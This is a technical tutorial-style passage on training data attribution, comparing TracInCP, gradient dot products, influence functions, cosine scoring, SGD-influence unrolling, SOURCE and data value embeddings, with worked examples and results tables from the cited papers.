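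Suppose training saved $k$ checkpoints, at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$. The checkpoint version of the score, TracInCP, is

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L_V(\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i}).$$

The formula assumes that training uses each sample exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, so each interval contributes one term per sample. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch (a full pass over the data) satisfies this. Garima and colleagues' image experiments used a checkpoint every 30 epochs, so one term represents 30 uses of a sample. This shrinks every sample's score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. Dropping the factor $1/b$ doesn't change it either. The ranking becomes less accurate if training uses some samples more often than others, because the formula doesn't count the extra uses.

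Checkpoint scoring also assumes a constant learning rate $\eta_i$ within each interval, whereas many schedules lower the rate at every step. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses checkpoint scores to select fine-tuning data for language models, with the learning rate averaged over each epoch. With the exact rates, a sample could score higher just because it came up earlier in the epoch.

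The riskiest assumption is that the first checkpoint after a sample's visit can be used in place of the parameters at the visit. In the two-step run with sample A and its near-copy A′, suppose the only checkpoint is the final one, at $\theta=0.75$. Both samples have a gradient of −0.25 there, so each scores $0.5\times0.25\times0.25=0.031$. The total is 0.0625, less than a seventh of the true fall in loss of 0.469. A checkpoint from before the first step would have given each sample a score of 0.5, and the total would have been more than twice the true fall.

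On the other hand, the two copies now get equal scores, whereas the step-by-step credits were 0.375 and 0.094. Garima and colleagues count this as an improvement, since another run would shuffle the data differently. They also interpret the formula as an estimate of what would have happened if the model had trained on $z$ at each checkpoint. Under that reading, $z$ need not have been in the training set, so the score can rank candidate data that the model has never seen.

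### Which checkpoints carry the signal

Late checkpoints usually contribute little to the score. Each checkpoint's term multiplies two gradients, so if both shrink to a tenth of their earlier size, the term shrinks to a hundredth. A falling learning rate reduces it further. Garima and colleagues' learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0001 in their run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

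"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" compares TracInCP with the step-by-step score for 100 test images on MNIST, where computing the step-by-step score was feasible. A single checkpoint from the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step score than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the correlation, and checkpoints from periods when the loss fell rapidly worked better than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

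The first-order expansion explains this. The fall in validation loss over a step is roughly the sum of the batch members' terms, so a stretch of training in which the loss drops quickly must contain large terms, which dominate the total. Checkpoints from such a stretch are therefore more useful for approximating the total than checkpoints from a plateau, where the terms add almost nothing. The very start of training can also be a poor choice, because the loss may still be fluctuating and the gradients change quickly between steps.

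These comparisons measure agreement with TracIn, not with a sample's effect on the final model. Checkpoints that closely reproduce the credit TracIn assigns for early training steps also reproduce credit for changes that later training may have undone.

Xia and colleagues got better results when they selected training data with four checkpoints instead of one. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer samples. The model's average score over three benchmarks was 49.3 when they selected the samples with four checkpoints, 47.8 with one checkpoint, and 46.0 at random.

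### Finding mislabelled samples

The early evidence for TracInCP came mainly from a test of whether it could find wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 training set, each to the wrong class to which a previously trained model gave the highest probability. They then trained an image classifier on the altered data and ranked the training samples by score. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the altered labels, compared with under 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that attributes predictions through the last layer's activations. A random ordering would place 20% of the altered labels in that range, while a perfect one would place them all in the first 10%.

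The score in this test was self-influence, in which each training sample also serves as its own validation example:

$$\mathrm{Self}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\|\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\|^2.$$

Garima and colleagues computed the score from the last layer's gradients alone. For a standard classifier, the size of that gradient equals the size of the error in the predicted probabilities times the size of the layer's input. The score therefore mostly measures how badly the model's prediction disagreed with the given label at each checkpoint. By the end of training, the model fitted 99.6% of the labels, including wrong ones, so most of the signal probably came from earlier checkpoints. Different checkpoints also exposed different errors. The epoch 30 checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the epoch 150 checkpoint ranked more mislabelled trucks there.

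Finding outliers in this way is a different task from predicting validation loss. Self-influence contains no validation gradient and is never negative. A mislabelled photograph and a rare but correctly labelled one can both have large gradients, though the first probably harms the model and the second may help it.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, measured the correlation between the share of mislabelled samples an influence method catches and the accuracy after retraining. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned several language models, removed the 30% of samples with the lowest influence scores and trained again. For TracIn scores averaged over layers and validation samples, the rank correlation was 0.4 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.6 for both Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. With the Llama model, none of the methods did better than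 removing samples at random, even when they caught a large share of the wrong labels.

### The final model and the identity matrix

If TracInCP uses only the finished model, what remains, up to a constant, is the same gradient dot product that results from replacing the inverse Hessian by the identity matrix. Yang and colleagues call this score Inner Product. Their defence of it, that a heavily damped influence function ranks samples in much the same way, can be made precise. When the damping term $\lambda$ is larger than every eigenvalue of $H$ in absolute value,

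$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac{H}{\lambda}+\frac{H^2}{\lambda^2}-\cdots\Big).$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the terms after the first become negligible and the damped inverse approaches $I/\lambda$. Dividing every score by the same $\lambda$ doesn't change the ranking, so when $\lambda$ is large, replacing the damped inverse with the identity can reorder only samples with nearly tied scores.

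That agreement says nothing about accuracy. Take the earlier example with validation gradient $(1,1)$, sample gradient $(3,-1)$ and a diagonal Hessian with entries 10 and 1. The damped score is

$$\frac{3}{10+\lambda}-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

Without damping, the score is −0.7, and the sample is harmful. The score rises to −0.23 at $\lambda=1$, zero at $\lambda=3.5$, and +0.06 at $\lambda=10$, where the sample wrongly looks helpful, as it does under the dot product. The two scores agree at large $\lambda$ because the damping outweighs the curvature, which determines the correct sign in this example.

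Damping penalizes parameter movement, so strong damping leaves only a tiny step along the sample's gradient. The dot product of the sample's gradient and the validation gradient is therefore a sound estimate of how one more small SGD step on the sample would change the final model's validation loss. It does not directly estimate the effect of retraining without the sample.

A better argument for the dot product is that the alternative, influence functions, may be unusable. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, first tried influence functions on a driving model with about ten million parameters. They used LiSSA, a randomized method for applying the inverse Hessian to a vector, with damping of 0.1. Three repeats of the same calculation should have given nearly the same vector, with cosine similarities near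 1, but the similarities were −0.15, −0.28 and −0.05. The dot product gives the same score each time, although that score can still be wrong.

### What the tests of the final-model score found

Yang and colleagues began with two small synthetic problems. The first used logistic regression on 150 training points in two separable classes, with 10 labels flipped. Dot products and influence functions ranked the points almost identically. The second used a small neural network on 200 points in two interlocking half-moons, with 20 labels flipped. The influence function mixed flipped points with normal ones, while the dot product separated them clearly.

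The logistic regression has only two input features, so curvature can differ in few directions, which makes it an easy case for replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. The dot product gave wrong signs on Koh and Liang's digit classifier, which is also convex but has far more inputs. The half-moon result compares how well the two scores find flipped labels and doesn't compare either score with retraining.

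In larger tests on image collections with real annotation errors, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier, removed the 5% of training samples that each method scored as most harmful, and trained again. One version of CIFAR-10N has about 9% wrong labels, and another has about 40%. The last column averages over five datasets.

| Samples removed according to | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Average accuracy (%) |
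|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.90 |
| Dot product averaged over training checkpoints | 90.48 | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.07 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 92.13 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 82.05 |
| Dot product, final model | 92.42 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 82.27 |
| Self-influence, final model | 92.03 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 82.45 |
| Dot product, dropout ensemble | 92.26 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.93 |

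On average, the final-model dot product did slightly better than LiSSA, but self-influence, which ignores the validation set, did better than both. Self-influence also beat the plain dot product on average when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other kinds of network. Since a score can do well on this test without using any validation data, the dot product's result is weak evidence that it measures influence on validation loss.

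Yang and colleagues report that the dot product runs over 100 times faster than the Hessian-based methods. On CIFAR-10N it took 0.03 seconds and LiSSA took 7.67, but these timings exclude computing the gradients, which took another 65 seconds. With that included, the totals are about 65 seconds for the dot product and 73 for LiSSA.

The dropout ensemble in the last row averages dot products over five altered copies of the final model:

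$$\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\nabla L_V(\tilde\theta_j)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\tilde\theta_j).$$

Each $\tilde\theta_j$ is the final model with a random selection of parameters, at most about 1%, set to zero. The idea is that training could have ended at many nearby solutions, and averaging over several makes the score depend less on any one of them. This averaging requires no extra training or saved checkpoints.

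On CIFAR-100N the ensemble raised accuracy from 60.59% to 62.25%, a gain well beyond the spread between repeated runs. The cause of the gain is less clear. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to the dropout rate, because rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave the same mean and standard deviation, to two decimal places, on all four datasets tested. But removing half of a network's parameters should change its gradients drastically, so it is more likely that the setting had no effect or that the results were copied across. Accuracy also didn't improve steadily with ensemble size. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 copies, it was 62.25%, 61.82%, 61.59% and 62.25% on CIFAR-100N.

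### Cancelling signs and badly timed checkpoints

In the table, averaging dot products over training checkpoints did worse than removing nothing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cancellation: a sample may help early in training and hurt later, and adding the two scores hides both effects. For example, a sample that scores +0.4 at one checkpoint and −0.3 at a later one has a total of +0.1. That total is correct as a record of the loss change credited to the sample, but the later −0.3 is more relevant for deciding whether the finished model should see the sample again.

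Differences in gradient size between checkpoints could also explain the poor result. Yang and colleagues' version of TracIn omits the learning rates and weights all checkpoints equally, so early checkpoints with large gradients can outweigh the rest. Garima and colleagues found that equal weights made little difference, but they were testing self-influence, where every term is a squared length and the terms can't cancel. Xia and colleagues, who normalize the gradients at each checkpoint, did better with four checkpoints than with one. This is consistent with the explanation based on gradient size, though their experiment differs from Yang and colleagues' in many other ways.

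When only one checkpoint is used, its timing is critical. Xia and colleagues scored samples with Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning it on any of the data, and training on the selected samples gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, about the same as random selection. A short warm-up on 5% of the data raised the average to 49.3. The two methods also differed in that the scores without a warm-up used plain gradients, while those with one used Adam updates. But plain gradients after a full warm-up gave 49.7, so the missing warm-up was probably the main problem.

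Scoring too late underestimates the influence of samples that the model has already fitted almost perfectly. Their gradients are close to zero, so their scores are too, however much the model learned from them. Vitel and Chhabra found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss worked better than the last one.

### Large gradients, short answers and cosine similarity

A gradient dot product combines direction and size:

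$$\nabla L_V^{\top}\nabla\ell(z)=\|\nabla L_V\|\;\|\nabla\ell(z)\|\;\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. At any one checkpoint the validation gradient is the same for every sample, so the ranking depends on the sample's gradient length and the cosine. A long enough gradient can put a sample near the top or bottom even if it points in only a vaguely relevant direction.

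When Garima and colleagues studied a text classifier, they found that misclassified training samples had such large gradients that they appeared in the lists of strong proponents or opponents for many unrelated test examples. They filtered these samples out before examining the lists, which made the lists easier to interpret but also removed samples with some of the largest estimated effects.

In language models, the length of the text produces a similar distortion. Xia and colleagues' training samples consist of an instruction and a completion, the answer that the model should learn to give. A sample's loss is the average over the tokens (words or word fragments) of the completion, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. Suppose each token gradient is a shared vector $s$ plus independent noise with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. For a completion of $n_c$ tokens, the expected squared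 length of the average is

$$\|s\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_c}.$$

Noise cancels more in long completions than in short ones, so short completions have larger gradients. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since neighbouring words are related, but they observed the predicted pattern. Longer completions had smaller gradients, and the Adam updates that LESS compares with the validation gradients were smaller too.

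They then selected data with the dot product and with cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by both vectors' norms. The table gives the score on each benchmark and, in brackets, the average length of the selected samples.

| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105.4) | 52.7 (105.4) | 38.9 (105.4) |
| Dot product | 47.3 (11.3) | 52.3 (19.7) | 37.4 (19.0) |
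| Cosine similarity | 50.2 (15.1) | 56.2 (44.4) | 41.5 (101.2) |

Selecting samples by dot product favored very short ones for all three benchmarks and did worse than random selection on two. Cosine similarity did better on all three benchmarks. The samples it selected for MMLU were still short, which makes sense because MMLU is a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. For BBH, which requires written-out reasoning, the selected samples were about as long as the random ones.

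Xia and colleagues argue that the problem comes from selecting whole samples by their leverage over one update, not from the first-order formula. Although a sample with a large gradient does have more leverage, a model trained only on short answers doesn't learn to write long ones. Scoring individual tokens would address the cause, but they judged that it would take too much computation.

Cosine similarity stops samples from ranking highly through gradient size alone. It also keeps each checkpoint's contribution between −1 and 1 before the learning rate applies, so early checkpoints can't dominate just because their gradients are larger. But it discards information about how much a sample would change the model. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,1)$ and two samples have gradients $(0.01,0.01)$ and $(3,1)$. Their dot products with the validation gradient are 0.02 and 4, so an SGD step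 on the second lowers validation loss about 200 times as much. Their cosines are 1 and 0.89, so the first sample ranks higher even though the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Cosine scores also don't add up to an estimate of the total loss change.

Cosine similarity can also be inaccurate. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) found that its scores correlated better than the dot product's with the effects of retraining without whole datasets in five of six comparisons, but half of its correlations were still negative.

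### Scores from the last layer

Researchers often compute gradients for the last layer only, to save memory and time. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that this makes the scores less informative. Many samples use the same features in the last layer, so their gradients push the same weights hard in conflicting directions and mostly cancel. To quantify this for a group of weights $W$, they divide the total length of all samples' gradients by the distance that the weights actually moved:

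$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_i \eta_i\sum_{z}\|\nabla_W\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\|}{\sum_i\|W_{t_{i+1}}-W_{t_i}\|}.$$

A high ratio means that samples get large scores through weights that barely changed. In a small news classifier, $C$ was 1,863 for the first layer, 2,966 for the last, and 16,789 for the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Leaving out the bias terms improved the scores, even though they were only 102 of about 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings.

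Yeh and colleagues then removed the strongest proponents of individual test examples and retrained. If the scores are right, the model's probability for the correct answer should fall. For a BERT language model trained to detect toxic comments, it fell by an average of 0.013 with last-layer scores and 0.100 with scores from the word embeddings, the model's first layer. The embedding scores involve only words that appear in both the training and test texts, but they also reflect context because the gradients have passed back through every later layer. Yeh and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, print their formula with a minus sign in front but treat high scores as marking helpful examples, so anyone copying either formula should drop the sign.

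Vitel and Chhabra dispute the explanation. In their retraining tests, a layer's cancellation ratio was almost unrelated to how useful its scores were, with rank correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. The middle attention layers often worked best in the larger models, although the word embeddings still worked best for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large. They measured accuracy on a whole task after removing many samples, whereas Yeh and colleagues measured predictions for individual examples, so both sets of results can be correct.

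Vitel and Chhabra found the last layer weak when they averaged scores over validation samples in the usual way. They then tried voting, in which each correctly predicted validation sample casts votes against the training samples it ranks lowest, so the size of the scores no longer counts. On Mistral 7B, this moved last-layer TracIn from 12th place to joint first among the combinations of method and layer. Much of the last layer's apparent weakness therefore came from averaging, which lets a few very large scores outweigh the rest. However, voting made cosine scores worse on the same model.

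## How later SGD steps change an early sample's effect

A gradient dot product covers only the step at which training used the sample. That step also changes the parameters from which every later update starts, so the later gradients change slightly too. By the end of training, the original change may have shrunk, grown or changed direction. Unrolling follows it through all the later updates to estimate the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect.

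### Following a skipped update to the end of training

Hara and colleagues call the resulting difference in parameters SGD-influence, and estimate it without running training again. Suppose the run used $z$ at step $s$, and let $\delta_t=\theta'_t-\theta_t$ be the gap between the run that skips it and the actual run. Just after step $s$, the gap is exactly the missing piece of the update:

$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

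From then on, both runs use the same batches but compute their gradients at different parameters. Writing $g_t(\theta)$ for the batch gradient at $\theta$ and subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta_t\big(g_t(\theta'_t)-g_t(\theta_t)\big)\approx(I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $B_t$ at $\theta_t$. The approximation holds when the gap is small enough for the gradient to change linearly across it. Applying it at every later step, then multiplying by the final validation gradient, gives the score:

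$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L_V(\theta_T)^{\top}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

In the two-step run with sample A and its near-copy A′, skipping A leaves a gap of −0.5 after the first step. The curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the second step halves the gap to exactly −0.25, and the run ends at 0.5 instead of 0.75. Multiplying this gap by the final validation gradient, also −0.25, gives A a score of 0.0625, while the true trajectory-specific value is 0.094. The error comes entirely from treating the validation loss as linear across the gap. In a neural network the curvature also changes, so the calculated gap is approximate too.

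The calculation is cheapest backwards, because then it needs only vectors. Start with $u=\nabla L_V(\theta_T)$ and go from step $T-1$ down to step 0, doing two things at each step $t$:

1. For each sample $z$ in $B_t$, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$ to its score.
2. Replace $u$ by $u-\eta_t H_t u$.

The second line requires one Hessian-vector product, so SGD-influence is Hessian-free only in the older sense of the term.

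At each step, $u$ is the gradient of the *final* validation loss with respect to the parameters just after that step. TracIn instead uses the validation gradient at the current parameters, so it measures how much a sample lowers the loss at that step, whereas SGD-influence estimates how much of that reduction remains at the end of training.

One backward pass scores every training sample for a given validation set, but it requires the parameters, batch and learning rate from every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Hydra, a less demanding method, sets every $H_t$ to zero, which leaves the dot product of the final validation gradient with the sample's gradient at its own step. In a comparison on small images of clothing, Bae, Lin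 and colleagues found that accurate curvature was important for good attribution.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose two samples appear in the same batch ten steps before the end of training. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout and the final validation gradient is $(1,1)$. The loss has curvature 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. One sample's gradient is $(3,0)$ and the other's is $(0,1)$.

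| | Sample with gradient (3, 0) | Sample with gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature $h$ along its gradient | 2 | 0.1 |
| Dot product | 3 | 1 |
| Factor at each later step, $1-\eta h$ | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Share left after ten steps | 0.107 | 0.904 |
| Score after propagation | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The scores leave out the factor $\eta/b$, which is the same for both samples. By dot product, the first sample matters three times as much as the second. After propagation, the second matters almost three times as much as the first, and the order changes at the sixth later step. Later updates pull the runs with and without the sample together quickly in the steep direction but hardly at all in the flat one.

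Propagation can also change the sign of a score. A sample with gradient $(3,-1)$ also looks helpful by dot product, but after ten steps it scores $0.32-0.90=-0.58$, because the helpful part has faded much more than the harmful part.

The gap grows at each step where the loss curves downward, because $h$ is negative there and the factor $1-\eta h$ is greater than 1. If $\eta h$ is greater than 1, the gap changes sign at every step, and if $\eta h$ is greater than 2, the gap also grows.

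### Tests on 200 samples

Hara and colleagues checked the estimates on problems small enough that they could rerun training without each sample in turn. They drew 200 training and 200 validation samples from each of three datasets: census records (Adult), messages from two newsgroups, and handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. They trained a logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight units on each dataset, for between 5 and 20 epochs. They repeated the experiment for 100 random draws.

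The table compares the estimates with the true effects. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 20 samples with the most extreme true effects, ten at each end, and the 20 that the method picks. It is the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Dataset and model | Tau, SGD-influence | Tau, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence | Jaccard, influence function |
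|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult, network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Newsgroups, network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The estimates are very good for logistic regression but much weaker for the networks, even though these networks are tiny. A tau of 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.25 means that the method found about eight of the 20 most important samples.

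The comparison gives SGD-influence an advantage over influence functions because the true effects came from rerunning the same SGD schedule. SGD-influence estimates the effect of such a rerun, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of retraining to the minimum. The true effects were also calculated by multiplying the actual parameter gaps by the validation gradient, so the test leaves out any error from treating the validation loss as linear.

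### From repeated steps to the inverse Hessian

If training keeps using a sample, each use leaves a change in the parameters that later steps wear down. Near a minimum with constant curvature $h$ and learning rate $\eta$, a change made $k$ steps ago has shrunk by the factor $(1-\eta h)^k$. Adding up the changes over a long run gives a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\eta(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{\eta}{1-(1-\eta h)}=\frac1h,\qquad\text{provided } 0<\eta h<2.$$

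The learning rate cancels, and with many parameters the sum is the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$. An average step uses a given sample $b/n$ times, and each use moves the parameters by $\eta/b$ times the sample's gradient, so a factor of $1/n$ remains. If training goes on long enough near one minimum, unrolling therefore gives a total gap of $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$, the same as the classical influence function.

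The number of steps needed depends heavily on the direction. In the example above, the sum reaches 95% of its limit within 14 steps for curvature 2, but takes about 300 steps for curvature 0.1. If training stops earlier, the sample has less influence in the flat direction than the inverse Hessian predicts.

Wang and colleagues derive the same link by averaging over the steps at which a single use of the sample could have occurred. They assume that the learning rate is constant and that all checkpoints and Hessians are nearly identical, and they conclude that the influence function is a poor substitute for unrolling because real training violates all of these assumptions. But *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves the link under weaker assumptions. If the parameters converge to a local minimum, the unrolled response converges to the influence-function formula even though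 the parameters and curvature change along the way. The Hessian can't be inverted in directions with zero curvature, so the paper's formula uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the other directions. Failure to converge is thus the more serious problem for large models, because their training usually stops well short of a minimum.

Bae, Lin and colleagues use the finite version of the sum in a method called SOURCE. They divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each one. They also ignore correlations between steps. For a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, the sum in a direction of curvature $h$ is approximately

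$$\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K h}}{h},$$

and a change from an earlier segment shrinks by the factor $e^{-\bar\eta K h}$ as it passes through. A sample's score adds up its effects from all segments, each reduced by the segments that follow, and multiplies the total by the final validation gradient.

The formula also explains damping. It behaves much like $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$, so a damped influence function roughly imitates a training run of limited length. With $\bar\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, the implied damping is 0.1:

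| Curvature | Inverse, $1/h$ | Finite sum | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

For a very short segment, the sum is about $\bar\eta K$ in every direction, so the score becomes proportional to the gradient dot product. For very long training, the same formula gives the influence function.

SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's main experiments). It averages over a sample's possible positions within a segment, so it estimates the sample's typical effect and can't distinguish between two uses of it in the same segment. It also builds an approximate curvature matrix for each segment, so it isn't Hessian-free.

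SOURCE's advantage is clearest where the classical assumptions fail. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data with deliberately corrupted targets, then tested how well each method predicted the results of retraining on random subsets. SOURCE did best, followed by TracIn and then influence functions, although influence functions had beaten TracIn on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE also did well when training switched to a second dataset and the task was to trace the final model's behaviour back to the first. Influence functions can't treat training on the first dataset as a separate stage.

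### Skipping a sample in every epoch

The sums above treat each use of a sample as a separate omission and add the results. Hara and colleagues do the same when training lasts several epochs. But in a run that never uses $z$, each omission starts from parameters that the earlier ones have already changed. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, show that the usual propagation therefore counts too much curvature. When $z$ comes up again, the alternative run skips it again, so the curvature of $z$'s own loss should not pull the two runs together at that step. For the steps that use $z$, the corrected rule is

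$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\Big(I-\eta_t H_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla^2\ell(z;\theta_t)\Big)\delta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

If the two-step run uses A twice and never uses A′, the parameter again goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. Without A it stays at 0, so the true gap is −0.75. Omitting each use separately and adding the gaps gives −0.5. The first use contributes −0.25, because the second step halves its gap of −0.5, and the second use contributes −0.25. Under the corrected rule, the second step no longer shrinks the first gap, so the total is $-0.5-0.25=-0.75$, which matches the true gap.

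The correction is smaller with larger batches, because $z$ contributes only a fraction of each batch's curvature. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 100 samples, the classical formula's entire 1% error comes from omitting this correction. The error can be much larger for a sample whose loss has unusually high curvature.

In tests on Adult, newsgroup messages and MNIST, the correction lowered the root-mean-square error for neural networks by up to 17% and raised Kendall's tau by up to 38%. Over long runs, it roughly halved the error for networks and cut it by up to 86% for convex models. Shi and colleagues also derive that, for non-convex losses, the corrected error is at most of order $N^{-3/2}$ times the original error, where $N$ is the number of steps. That would imply a thousandfold improvement for a run of 100 steps, so the result is more informative about worst-case bounds than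 about typical errors.

The correction makes the method considerably slower because each sample now has its own propagation rule, so one backward pass can no longer be used for all of them. The problem doesn't arise when training passes over the data only once.

### Data value embeddings

SGD-influence starts from a validation gradient, so a new validation set requires another pass through the whole run. Wang and colleagues instead store the propagated gap itself, which they call a data value embedding:

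$$E_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{b}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

The sample's score for a validation example is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient at the final model. Users can choose validation examples after training, and scoring the training samples against a new one requires only its gradient and one dot product per sample.

To avoid Hessian-vector products for every sample, they replace each batch Hessian by an average of gradient outer products:

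$$H_t\approx\frac1b\sum_{z'\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^{\top}.$$

This makes the method Hessian-free in another sense. Curvature remains in the formula, but only gradients go into the calculation. Multiplying out the product then gives each embedding in terms of the later ones:

$$E_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\Big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)\big)\,E_t(z')\Big].$$

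The calculation starts at the last step, where an embedding is the sample's gradient times $\eta/b$, and works backwards. A running matrix that sums $E_t(z')\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^{\top}$ over the steps already covered contains everything needed to compute the next embedding, so there is no need to compare every pair of samples. At full size, that matrix would be as large as the Hessian, so large models need compressed gradients.

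The recursion shows how later data weakens an early sample's effect. Each later sample subtracts its own embedding from the early sample's, scaled by the dot product of their two gradients, so a later sample with an orthogonal gradient subtracts nothing. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that similar later samples make an earlier one redundant.

A later sample that contradicts the earlier one also weakens the earlier one's effect. Reversing a gradient's sign reverses both the dot product and the embedding, so the subtracted term stays the same. The later sample pushes both runs towards its own target, which shrinks the difference between them whether or not that target agrees with the earlier sample's.

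### Why gradient outer products can misjudge curvature

Wang and colleagues call their replacement the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation, and Deng and colleagues use the same name. The name normally refers to a different matrix, computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters while keeping the exact curvature of the loss in those outputs. For ordinary classification, that matrix equals the Fisher matrix, an average of gradient outer products over labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. The formula above instead contains the *empirical* Fisher matrix, which uses the labels in the dataset.

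The squared gradient can differ greatly from the true curvature. Suppose a binary classifier has a single output, the log-odds, and gives the correct label probability $q$. The true curvature of the loss in that output is $q(1-q)$, while the squared gradient is $(1-q)^2$.

| Probability of the given label | True curvature | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
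| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The outer product gives about a hundredth of the true curvature for a sample that the model already fits well, and nine times the true curvature for a badly fitted one, such as a mislabelled sample. The paper's derivation drops a term containing the second derivative of the predicted probability as negligible, but at a probability of 0.99 that term accounts for 99% of the curvature.

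The errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that labels it rates at 90% are correct 90% of the time. Good calibration is more plausible for a language model that sees each text once than for a classifier that has memorized its training set. The memorizing classifier's gradients are tiny, so the estimated curvature is close to zero and early changes seem to last longer than they do. The outer products also can't represent negative curvature, so the method leaves out any growth that negative curvature would cause.

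### What the error bounds assume

Hara et al. and Wang et al. each bound the distance between the true parameter gap and the unrolled estimate for non-convex losses. Both proofs use exact Hessians, so the bounds don't include the error from the outer-product approximation. The proofs also assume that gradient norms are at most $G$ and that the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space.

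In both proofs, the error arises because the estimator uses the curvature at $\theta_t$, while the true gap depends on the curvature between $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$. At each step, this adds an error of at most $\eta_t L\|\delta_t\|^2$. If the curvature can be as large as $\Lambda$ in magnitude, each later step can magnify that error by up to $1+\eta_t\Lambda$.

| | Hara and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
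|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $\gamma/\sqrt T$ at every step | $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$ |
| Limit on curvature | $\Lambda$ | $\Lambda/\sqrt t$ |
| Sum of learning rates | $\gamma\sqrt T$ | at most $2C$ |
| Error bound | $e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\,\gamma^2TG^2L/\Lambda$ | $\frac{32}{3}G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}$ |

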